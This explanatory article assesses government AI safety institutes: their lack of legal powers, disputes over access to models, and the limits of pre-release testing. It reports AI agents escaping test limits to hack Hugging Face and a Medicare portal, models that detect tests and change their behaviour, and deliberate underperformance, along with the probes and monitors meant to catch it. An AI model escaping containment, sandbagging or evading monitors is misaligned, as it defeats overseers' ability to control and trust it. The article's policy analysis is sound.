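# Critiques and assessments of the AI Safety Institute model of governance

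## What is an AI safety institute, and who has assessed the model?

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches the risks they pose. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and by October 2024 seven jurisdictions had one or a similar body. Nearly all of these bodies lack legal power over AI companies. They test the models that developers agree to show them, report what they find and leave release decisions to the company. Supporters think this voluntary arrangement lets a small expert body work quickly and get access at all, while critics think it is the central weakness of the institute model.

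### From a taskforce to a network

The idea of an AI safety institute came from the British government. In April 2023 ministers announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to focus government work on the most advanced models. They renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when they hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. The American government announced its own institute at the same summit, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes all three as heavily influenced by the British process.

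*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) sets out the British government's case for testing AI models itself. Companies did most of the testing of the strongest models themselves, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that only governments hold. Under the same paper, the British institute (UK AISI) would not be a regulator, declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions. A complaint that it cannot stop a release is therefore a criticism of its design.

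In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in an international network. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), written at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington before the network's first meeting that November, notes that the founding statement named no specific goals or mechanisms. By then Kenya had joined, Germany and Italy had dropped out, and neither Kenya nor Australia had said whether it would found an institute. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US institute, now lists it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

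### What the first institutes have in common

Araujo and colleagues group the British, American and Japanese institutes as the "first wave". They define these as technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers.

Institutes lack regulatory powers for a practical reason. An agency that hands out money or penalties needs slow procedures to keep it fair and transparent, while a body that only tests and advises can stay small and fill its posts with specialists. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training language models on human feedback, and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, known for work on having AI systems debate each other as a safety method. Araujo and colleagues think being part of government still helps, because companies that refuse to cooperate can expect tougher measures later, under powers that other parts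 of the state could acquire.

First-wave institutes have three functions: research, standards and cooperation. All three involve evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Research improves the tests, standards turn them into procedures that others can repeat, and cooperation gives governments a shared way to discuss the results. The British institute, for instance, has worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The American one drafted guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models.

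When the definition appeared, it described plans as much as practice. In October 2024, only the British institute had published substantial work on concrete evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans, and the Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and draw on tests made elsewhere.

Other bodies fit the model less well. Singapore converted an existing research centre, Canada had announced an institute but shown little of it, and France gave innovation more weight. The EU AI Office is the main exception, because it enforces the EU's AI Act as well as testing models. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* even denies that it is an AISI, citing its slow hiring. The American institute had hired Christiano within 74 days of naming its leadership, while the AI Office still had no head for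 its safety unit after more than 100 days. That is a fair criticism of starting up inside an old bureaucracy, but it is little help in judging how a regulator with a testing arm performs once it has its staff.

If each institute runs similar tests on the same few models, every new one adds less. Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes specialise, with Japan and the Netherlands, for example, working on the governance of computing power because of their place in the chip industry. They also note that a research institute and an institute inside a regulator may not be free to share what they know about a model with each other. They add that some duplication is useful, since a second tester may catch what another missed.

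### What an institute does with a model

An institute's work starts with pre-deployment access, in which a developer voluntarily agrees to let the institute use a model before the public can. The US institute signed such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and voluntary agreements remain its stated method.

Institutes then test AI models. In its early evaluations, UK AISI checked whether a model could help with cyberattacks, whether it had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone could use to cause harm, whether it could carry out long sequences of actions by itself, and whether users could bypass its safeguards with prompts. Some tests run automatically, using large sets of tasks with scored answers. UK AISI has released Inspect, its software for running these tests, for anyone to use. Some testing is red teaming, in which people or programs attack a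 system to find its faults. Testers may attack the whole system or examine a single safeguard closely.

The results go back to the developer, which decides what to do next. Sometimes they also go to a partner institute. Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a safety evaluation before releasing the model in June 2024, and the American institute also received the results.

The last step is publication, which is selective. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised to share findings with other governments, companies and the public where it could do so safely and "appropriately", which leaves the institute considerable discretion. The obvious findings to withhold are those that would help an attacker or expose a trade secret.

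This sequence changes for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An institute can test these models after release and publish the results without anyone's permission. The US institute has done so with models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026.

### Functions, budgets and staff in 2024

CSIS reviewed the public statements of the network's members and found nine functions that an institute might have:

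1. technical research on safety tools
2. developing and distributing evaluation tools
3. testing AI systems
4. publishing standards and guidelines
5. spreading research and guidance to the public
6. forming consortia of researchers and other interested parties
7. promoting safety guidelines abroad
8. investigating breaches of domestic regulations
9. encouraging domestic innovation in AI

Most members planned to concentrate on the first seven. Only the EU, through its AI Office, took on investigating breaches. The survey records governments' stated plans from a time when most of the institutes were months old.

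Most institutes had annual budgets of around $10 million. UK AISI had far more, about £50 million a year, a figure that CSIS attributes to its own sources. Araujo and colleagues instead give £100 million until 2030, which would be well under £20 million a year. The Centre for Future Generations gives more detail, describing an initial investment of over £100 million plus a commitment to keep annual funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030, which is easier to reconcile with the CSIS estimate. The US institute had $10 million for 2024/25, and the Biden administration had requested another $47.7 million for the institute and related work on AI. Canada had pledged C$50 million.

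Staff numbers were small everywhere. CSIS reported that the more established institutes employed 20 to 30 people, while Araujo and colleagues put the American institute's staff at around a dozen. The EU AI Office's safety unit expected about 50. These figures date from the institutes' early days, and the British and American institutes have since been reorganised.

### New names and new homes

The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the abbreviation AISI. On 3 June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie), a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, carried a statement welcoming the survival of the institute's "core mission under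 a new name". NIST (2025) confirmed that CAISI would stay inside NIST and be industry's main government contact for testing.

The American institute was renamed a second time as a result of an executive order on what to call the technology, which the president signed on 29 September 2026 (Political Wire, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026). The order required every federal department and agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had reported the institute's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes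 its role in almost the same words as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is still part of NIST, and so of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

UK AISI kept its name but lost its parent department in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026), a former ministerial adviser attributed the decision to the wish for a "fresh start" on science funding. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns the institute to the Cabinet Office, together with AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. It also announces an AI Taskforce at the centre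 of government, connected to the 2023 taskforce only by name. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, would become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the new taskforce.

### Who has assessed the model

Most of the published assessments date from 2024, when the institutes had to be judged more on their design than on their record. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that the Nuffield Foundation set up and funds, published *Safety First?* that May. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Research Professional News reported in May 2024 that the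 House of Commons science committee admired the UK AI Safety Institute's "impressive and growing" team but had a "major concern" about its access to future models.

The tone of assessments had changed by October 2026, when Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report on AI safety and security.

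| Assessor | When | What they examined | Main verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | May 2024 | Evaluations as the main way of judging safety | Testing a model in isolation cannot establish that it is safe in use |
| Ziosi and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | July 2024 | Possible roles at home and abroad | Institutes could test models, develop standards and coordinate outside testers |
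| Centre for Future Generations, European think tank | September 2024 | Six institutes or equivalents | The UK leads; the EU AI Office is a poor fit for the role |
| Araujo and colleagues, IAPS | October 2024 | The three first-wave institutes | Promising, with problems of narrow focus, duplication and closeness to industry |
| CSIS, US think tank | Late 2024 | Members of the international network | Alike enough to cooperate, but in need of a few concrete goals |
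| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | November 2026 | UK safeguards against AI risks | Ten gaps, among them the lack of statutory powers for access to models |

The think tanks worked mostly from documents. Araujo and colleagues cite public sources in over a hundred footnotes and name no funder in their acknowledgements. The Centre for Future Generations also interviewed institute staff and other researchers. The Oxford workshop was small and met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a suggestion came from an official, an academic or a company.

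CSIS based its report on a document review and private conversations with officials, and Microsoft paid for it. Microsoft was also a member of the US institute's consortium and, in October 2024, was one of the companies that signed a letter urging Congress to authorise the institute in law. The report's count of nine functions is fairly reliable, since anyone can check it against the public statements, but its favourable account of companies' willingness to cooperate warrants more caution.

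These papers are also not fully independent of one another. Araujo and colleagues took most of their funding figures from the Centre for Future Generations, and they thank Claire Dennis, a co-author of the Oxford memo, for comments. The Centre based its classification of roles on the forthcoming IAPS work. Where the 2024 papers agree, it is partly because a small group of people read each other's drafts.

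The Commons committee is outside that circle, and it could summon witnesses. Its eleven members come from three parties, and Parliament pays for its work. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the opening hearing on 13 October. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and the committee immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. UK AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials. After the summer's reorganisation, UK AISI answers to the Cabinet Office, although the committee's formal job is to scrutinise the business department.

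## Can an institute oversee AI companies without legal powers?

An institute without legal powers can find dangerous capabilities and report them to companies and ministers, but it cannot make anyone act on its findings. It keeps its access to new models only as long as the companies, and the governments with authority over them, agree. Critics have called for statutory powers since 2024, but they propose different powers, some easier to justify than others.

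### Access, information and the power to stop

A power to demand access would let officials test a model without its developer's consent. A power to demand information would cover things testing may miss, such as a company's training data or incidents in which a system did something dangerous. A power to stop would let officials delay a release, attach conditions to it or take a product off the market. A government could adopt any of these powers without the others, and could give each to a different body.

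Events in 2026 strengthened the case for a power to demand information. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to the incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). An industry executive quoted in Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) said that another OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal and that the company took months to detect and disclose it. Testing before release cannot replace incident reports, because these systems did the damage while their developer was still testing them.

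### The comparison with drug approval

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) argues for a power to block releases by comparing AI with medicines. A drug company has to meet a regulator's standards for quality, safety and efficacy. The company may help design the measures used in trials, but the regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. On this view, UK AISI is like a body that tests a drug to standards the manufacturer alone has set and has no say over its approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute concludes that testing is "only meaningful" when the law also gives officials the power to approve products before sale.

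The Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK AISI and other regulators to be able to demand models, training data and documentation, block releases, and remove unsafe products from the market. Britain could make such access a condition of doing business with its nearly 70 million people. The institute estimates that an established safety regulator costs more than £100 million a year, about twice the annual budget that CSIS reported for UK AISI in 2024. It says AI skills and computing power could push the cost higher, perhaps requiring fees from industry. The estimate is a rule of thumb from other industries, not a costing of an AI regulator, but it suggests that money is a weak objection. The 2026 Budget alone added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

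A bigger problem with the comparison is that regulators approve a drug for a stated use in a known kind of patient, while a general-purpose model has no stated use. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself argues that safety depends on the product someone builds and the people who use it, so testing a model in isolation cannot show whether it is safe. An official who had to approve or block a model would therefore lack the evidence that a drug regulator has. The proposed remedy is for sector regulators to test products in context. That makes a power to block easier to defend for a voice-cloning app, one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's examples, than for the model it runs on.

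Later in 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute put the recommendation more cautiously. UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* describes blocking as a "possibility" and quotes Andrew Strait, then an associate director, warning policymakers against relying on evaluations alone.

The argument from incentives is stronger. Evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current tests suit companies better than the public, because companies put performance and reputational risks first. If a regulator could refuse approval, companies would have a reason to develop tests that answered the regulator's questions. The power to refuse approval might therefore be worth having even before tests are good enough to guide its use. But the claim that testing means little without this power is overstated, because a developer can still fix a fault that an institute finds, and a government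 can still change its policy.

### The case for leaving enforcement to others

Araujo and colleagues at IAPS argue that an institute finds it easier to work with companies if other agencies do the regulating. A company that shows an unreleased model to its regulator may be handing over evidence against itself, so showing it to a research body is less risky. This is a good argument for keeping enforcement out of the institute, but another agency could still have enforcement powers. The argument may even depend on this, since Araujo and colleagues expect companies to cooperate partly for fear of tougher measures.

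For much of UK AISI's existence, that fear had little basis. In July 2025, Feryal Clark, a minister, was asked in a parliamentary question whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. She replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Regulation at the point of use does not give testers access to a model before release.

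CSIS also defends the voluntary approach by comparing it to the US government's crash-test ratings for new cars. Carmakers do not have to earn a minimum number of stars, but they have a reason to improve because buyers can see the ratings. Published information can change an industry by itself, but the rest of the comparison weakens the case for the voluntary model. The US road safety agency buys its test cars from dealers, so it does not need manufacturers' permission, and it publishes the results whether or not manufacturers like them. It also enforces binding safety standards and can order recalls.

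An AI safety institute comes closest to the crash-test programme's approach when it downloads an open-weight model and publishes what it finds. It could also pay for ordinary access to a closed model after release, but by then the company has decided to release it. The crash-test programme supports the case for publishing comparable results, but it is weak evidence for doing without a regulator, because the United States also has a car safety regulator.

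Opponents of new powers also worry about losing access to the technology. Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer, and Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that regulatory friction already delays British access to American models. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US.

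These numbers are weaker evidence against statutory powers than they look. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7%. The four-point gap between Britain and the EU is a rough and generous estimate of how much stricter rules delay releases, since the EU also has other digital laws that can delay them. However, the percentages count every model equally, and a delay to the model that is best at finding software flaws could matter more than ten delays to minor ones.

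### What companies promised and what they delivered

Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to give UK AISI access to their latest models before release. Six months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had not provided the access requested. The Commons science committee was also worried, a concern that Computer Weekly traces to reporting by Politico. Several of the warnings from spring 2024 are therefore probably based on one news outlet's reporting and not fully independent of each other.

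In remarks that WiredGov published, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, called on the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models, and to be ready to legislate if regulators lacked the powers they needed. Naming companies would have taken little effort and no new law, but it would have required UK AISI to say publicly which models it had asked for and when. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill has reason to avoid doing that.

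Access then improved, with UK AISI's early test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June and the American agreements in August.

The next public dispute concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available in March 2025, weeks before publishing its safety documentation. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. They wanted Google to say which outside bodies tested its models and when. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI had been among the testers. This did not settle whether the testing came early enough to affect the release. A rule requiring companies to publish the dates of outside testing would have settled that question without giving anyone the power to block a release.

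### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

In late September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the American government had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the reason as "because they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, gives the more practical reason that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners. That makes some sense for a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, but it would justify a short delay better than a general rule.

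The companies did not object, according to Politico, as relayed by the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Anthropic then limited UK AISI's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, so access was already incomplete.

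The White House then reversed course. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The next day, 17 days after the reports of 25 September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal "a big win for the UK".

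It was a win, but the British government had needed one because a request from the White House was enough to override the companies' promises to the British government. The White House did not have to use any legal power, and the companies had no British legal duty to weigh against the request.

A British law requiring access would have helped somewhat by giving the companies a reason to resist the White House's request, and it might have turned a quiet request into an open disagreement between governments. But it could not have bound the White House, which could have imposed an export restriction instead. A company with contradictory orders from the two governments would probably obey its own government and keep the model out of Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges this difficulty in *Guardrails for growth*, noting that most of the leading models come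 from American and Chinese firms, which are beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

A statutory right of access therefore works better against a reluctant company than against a reluctant foreign government. To secure access even when the US government is reluctant, Britain needs an agreement with Washington that guarantees it and specifies when either side may suspend it.

### What Parliament and ministers propose

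The committee published its report five weeks after UK AISI got its access back. It called the institute's work "invaluable" and credited voluntary cooperation with making that work possible. But it said cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The ten gaps it listed therefore include the lack of statutory powers of access, mandatory incident reporting, and any power to restrict or halt deployment. Other gaps concern stages that pre-release testing largely misses, such as a company's internal use of a model before release and the irreversible publication of open weights.

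The committee wants a regulator separate from UK AISI. This would preserve the advantage that Araujo and colleagues see in a research body without enforcement duties, while making the threat behind its requests more credible. But companies would want to know what the institute passed on to the regulator, and if it passed on everything, they would treat the two as one body.

Other parliamentarians had already asked for new powers that September. Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports that peers wanted ministers to have emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates AI regulation, and the committee called for an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).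 The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress for people whom AI systems harm. A regulator for those issues would need different staff and evidence from one that decides whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

The government's own proposal is narrower. On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith, who opposes it, reads the new clause much more broadly. She says the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their own models, and sanction them if they refused. If an energy company or data centre relied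 on a model, the model and its developer could both come within the Bill as a critical supplier.

Both descriptions can be true, because a clause meant for investigating incidents can still be broadly worded. If Smith is right about its terms, it would provide access and information, at least for models that essential services use. Sanctions for refusing an inspection fall some way short of a power to stop a release on safety grounds. Smith also complains that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament about a day to examine it. The objection is reasonable for such a broad power, particularly as much of the detail will come later, in secondary legislation and after consultation with industry.

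The Bill was not yet law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office promised to pass it and announced a further amendment on whether its rules should cover government services. In the meantime, UK AISI depends on voluntary access.

The institute's directors had written to the prime minister the day before (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages to MPs, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could advance beyond people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed how uncertain this was. They did not ask for legal powers in either passage.

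The letter's effect nonetheless counts against the view that testing without powers is meaningless. Within a day, Burnham had published it, set out four principles for international agreement and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The principles include prompt reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers, possibly by experts working inside the companies. For now, though, Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with evaluation. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence and asked whether the companies would accept the principles. Burnham answered that some people in the industry were asking for intervention.

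### Brussels and Washington

The EU has gone furthest in writing powers into law. Under its AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike drug regulation, however, the Act does not require developers to get the regulator's approval before releasing a model.

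These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. After four months, it is too early to tell whether they make companies more careful or just slower to release models in Europe. But the Office's earlier difficulty in hiring specialists is a warning for Britain, because a power to evaluate models is of little use without people who can evaluate them.

In June 2026, a United States executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto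 AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

The US institute still has no power to stop a release, but it is part of a government that has shown it can stop one by other means. That gives American companies a good reason to cooperate that they don't have when the request comes from Britain. In that respect, the episode supports the IAPS view that a testing body can leave threats to others.

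But it is a poor model for anyone who wants predictable oversight. Drug companies know what evidence they must produce and who will judge it. In early November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders cannot check what standard an AI model has to meet or whether officials apply the same one to every company. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a statutory power to stop models. The American government has exercised such a power through export law, which was designed to control what leaves the country and could also be used to keep a model from British testers.

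## Can its tests show that an AI model is safe?

Tests can show that an AI model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. If a tester gets a model to give workable instructions for growing a virus, the model has that ability. If the tester tries and fails, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may have run out of time, asked in the wrong way or used a version that was never released. UK AISI accepts this and does not certify models. People disagree about how much governments and companies rely on its results anyway, and whether better testing could justify that reliance.

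### Three objections from 2024

The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticisms of testing draw on its own study, *Under the radar?* (2024), for which researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society. That is enough evidence to learn what can go wrong with tests, but not how often it does.

One objection is that developers can game tests, either by training a model on the questions or by picking the tests that suit it. UK AISI has a fairly good answer, because it writes many of its own questions and keeps the details confidential. For example, its chemistry and biology sets each contain more than 280 privately developed, open-ended questions. However, this secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good.

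Another objection is that the tested version may differ from the released one. Small changes to a model, including extra training by a customer, can alter its behaviour unpredictably and remove safety features. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which officials test one version and the public gets another. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, confirms that developers sometimes give testers versions with different safeguards from the public ones. Weaker safeguards can make it easier to measure what a model can do, but the results then reveal little about the protection the public gets. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests testing again after major changes, such as giving a model new tools. This would help if testers had the time and access.

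The most serious objection, which also weakens the comparison with drug approval, is that safety depends on who uses a system and for what. UK AISI partly addresses this with "human uplift" studies, which compare people using a model with people using only the internet. In one, non-experts with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). These studies test people and models together, but only for misuse, so they don't help a hospital determine whether a chatbot built on the same model is safe for its patients.

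### What testers can learn by sending prompts

Testers usually access a closed model through an API, which lets them send prompts and receive answers. They can score the answers, measure how often the model completes a task, and look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards. A single working jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail, and testers can find one without knowing how the model works internally.

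A test that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. As the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, testers who cannot see the training data will struggle to tell whether a model might have dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to look for. They also can't tell whether the developer could have prevented the problem by leaving some material out of that data.

Testers also do not know how close they have come to a model's limits. In one experiment, UK AISI staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around a model, without changing the model itself, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The institute says it may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot give them extra training and does not always build custom tools for them.

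Examining a model's internal activity would help testers detect deliberate underperformance, up to a point. UK AISI has tried "probes", small programs that look for signs of it in that activity. On small models, probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read only the model's output got worse as the tasks got harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model with a more complicated task.

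Time also limits what the tests can show. UK AISI's early plan had three levels of testing. Automated tests would take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, but would not be very accurate. Worrying results would lead to another week or two of manual work and, if necessary, several weeks of intensive attacks and studies with human volunteers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks before a release, often through a connection shared with other testers that limits how much they can use the model. Testers working under those conditions would struggle to get past the automated tests, even when the results were worrying.

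### Why 300 clean trials prove so little

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 requests, drawn independently and at random from the requests it will get in real use, and the model handles all of them safely. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 safe responses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%.

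A model that passes 300 trials without a failure could still fail about 1% of the time, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. Its true failure rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound on the failure rate is three divided by the number of clean trials, so lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

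UK AISI usually runs each task ten times per model. If a model failed at a dangerous task all ten times, its true success rate could, by the same calculation, still be as high as 26%. Averages over many tasks are more precise, so UK AISI can be more confident about trends than about whether a model can do a particular task.

Even the 1% bound holds only if the test requests resemble real ones, but attackers search for a request that works, then reuse it or pass it on. A model that handled 300 ordinary requests safely might fail nearly every time against someone with a good jailbreak, and testing it on another million ordinary requests would not reveal this.

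The bound also assumes that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), an announcement of the report, says that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour in response. A clean result from such a model may not show how it behaves in real use.

UK AISI has looked for the most worrying version of this, in which a model hides an ability by deliberately doing badly. It ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no model that wrote about intending to underperform. In a few cases, though, models noticed the test and acted differently. The result is mildly reassuring, but the monitor could only catch models that put their intentions into words. In December 2026, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*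 reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### What UK AISI promises, and what ministers say

UK AISI has been open about most of these limits from the start. Three months after its launch, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that its field had "virtually no established standards of best practice". It repeated that it did not aim to call any system safe. It added that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that it did not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback to developers. It later said the science was too young for certification.

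In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that UK AISI was failing to provide assurance that AI systems were safe. This partly held UK AISI to a promise it had never made. A fairer standard is the mission that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave it in 2023, which was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Discovering that a model can do something dangerous serves that mission, even if nobody can prove that another model is incapable of it.

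The complaint is fairer when aimed at the government, which has often described the tests more confidently than its own testers do. The UK government's press release for the Trends Report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, claims that no model in the tests "showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour". The Trends Report itself says only that there was no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves or underperform. It also warns that models might be underperforming in ways the institute's monitors cannot detect, and reports that testers got every system they tested to break its developer's rules.

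The press release also says that the results come from controlled tests and do not assess real-world risks. But the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes UK AISI's work as giving the public "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development". A certificate could serve that purpose, but UK AISI doesn't issue certificates. Companies also have an incentive to present its testing as evidence that they are responsible, as Google's reply to the parliamentarians in 2025 showed. Britain has no regulator that approves frontier models, so a test by UK AISI is the nearest thing to official approval, despite such disclaimers.

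### What the tests have found

By the end of 2025, UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems. The Trends Report was its first public analysis of the results, and it does not name the models or companies.

| What UK AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on cyber tasks suited to someone with up to three years' experience | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
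| Success on software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on simplified tasks involved in a model copying itself | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a system released six months later |

These results have held up well as a warning. In 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In 2026, it found that the length was doubling every few months and that recent models were ahead of the earlier trend. A government that read the 2025 results would have known that AI-assisted hacking was coming, even if it came faster than expected.

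The government's "40-fold improvement" in safeguards refers to the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, which rose from ten minutes to seven hours. The figure comes from two systems and covers only biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than most other kinds. Simple jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on other recent systems, and protection against other kinds of misuse was often much weaker. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. It also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, so companies cannot expect safeguards to improve just because models do.

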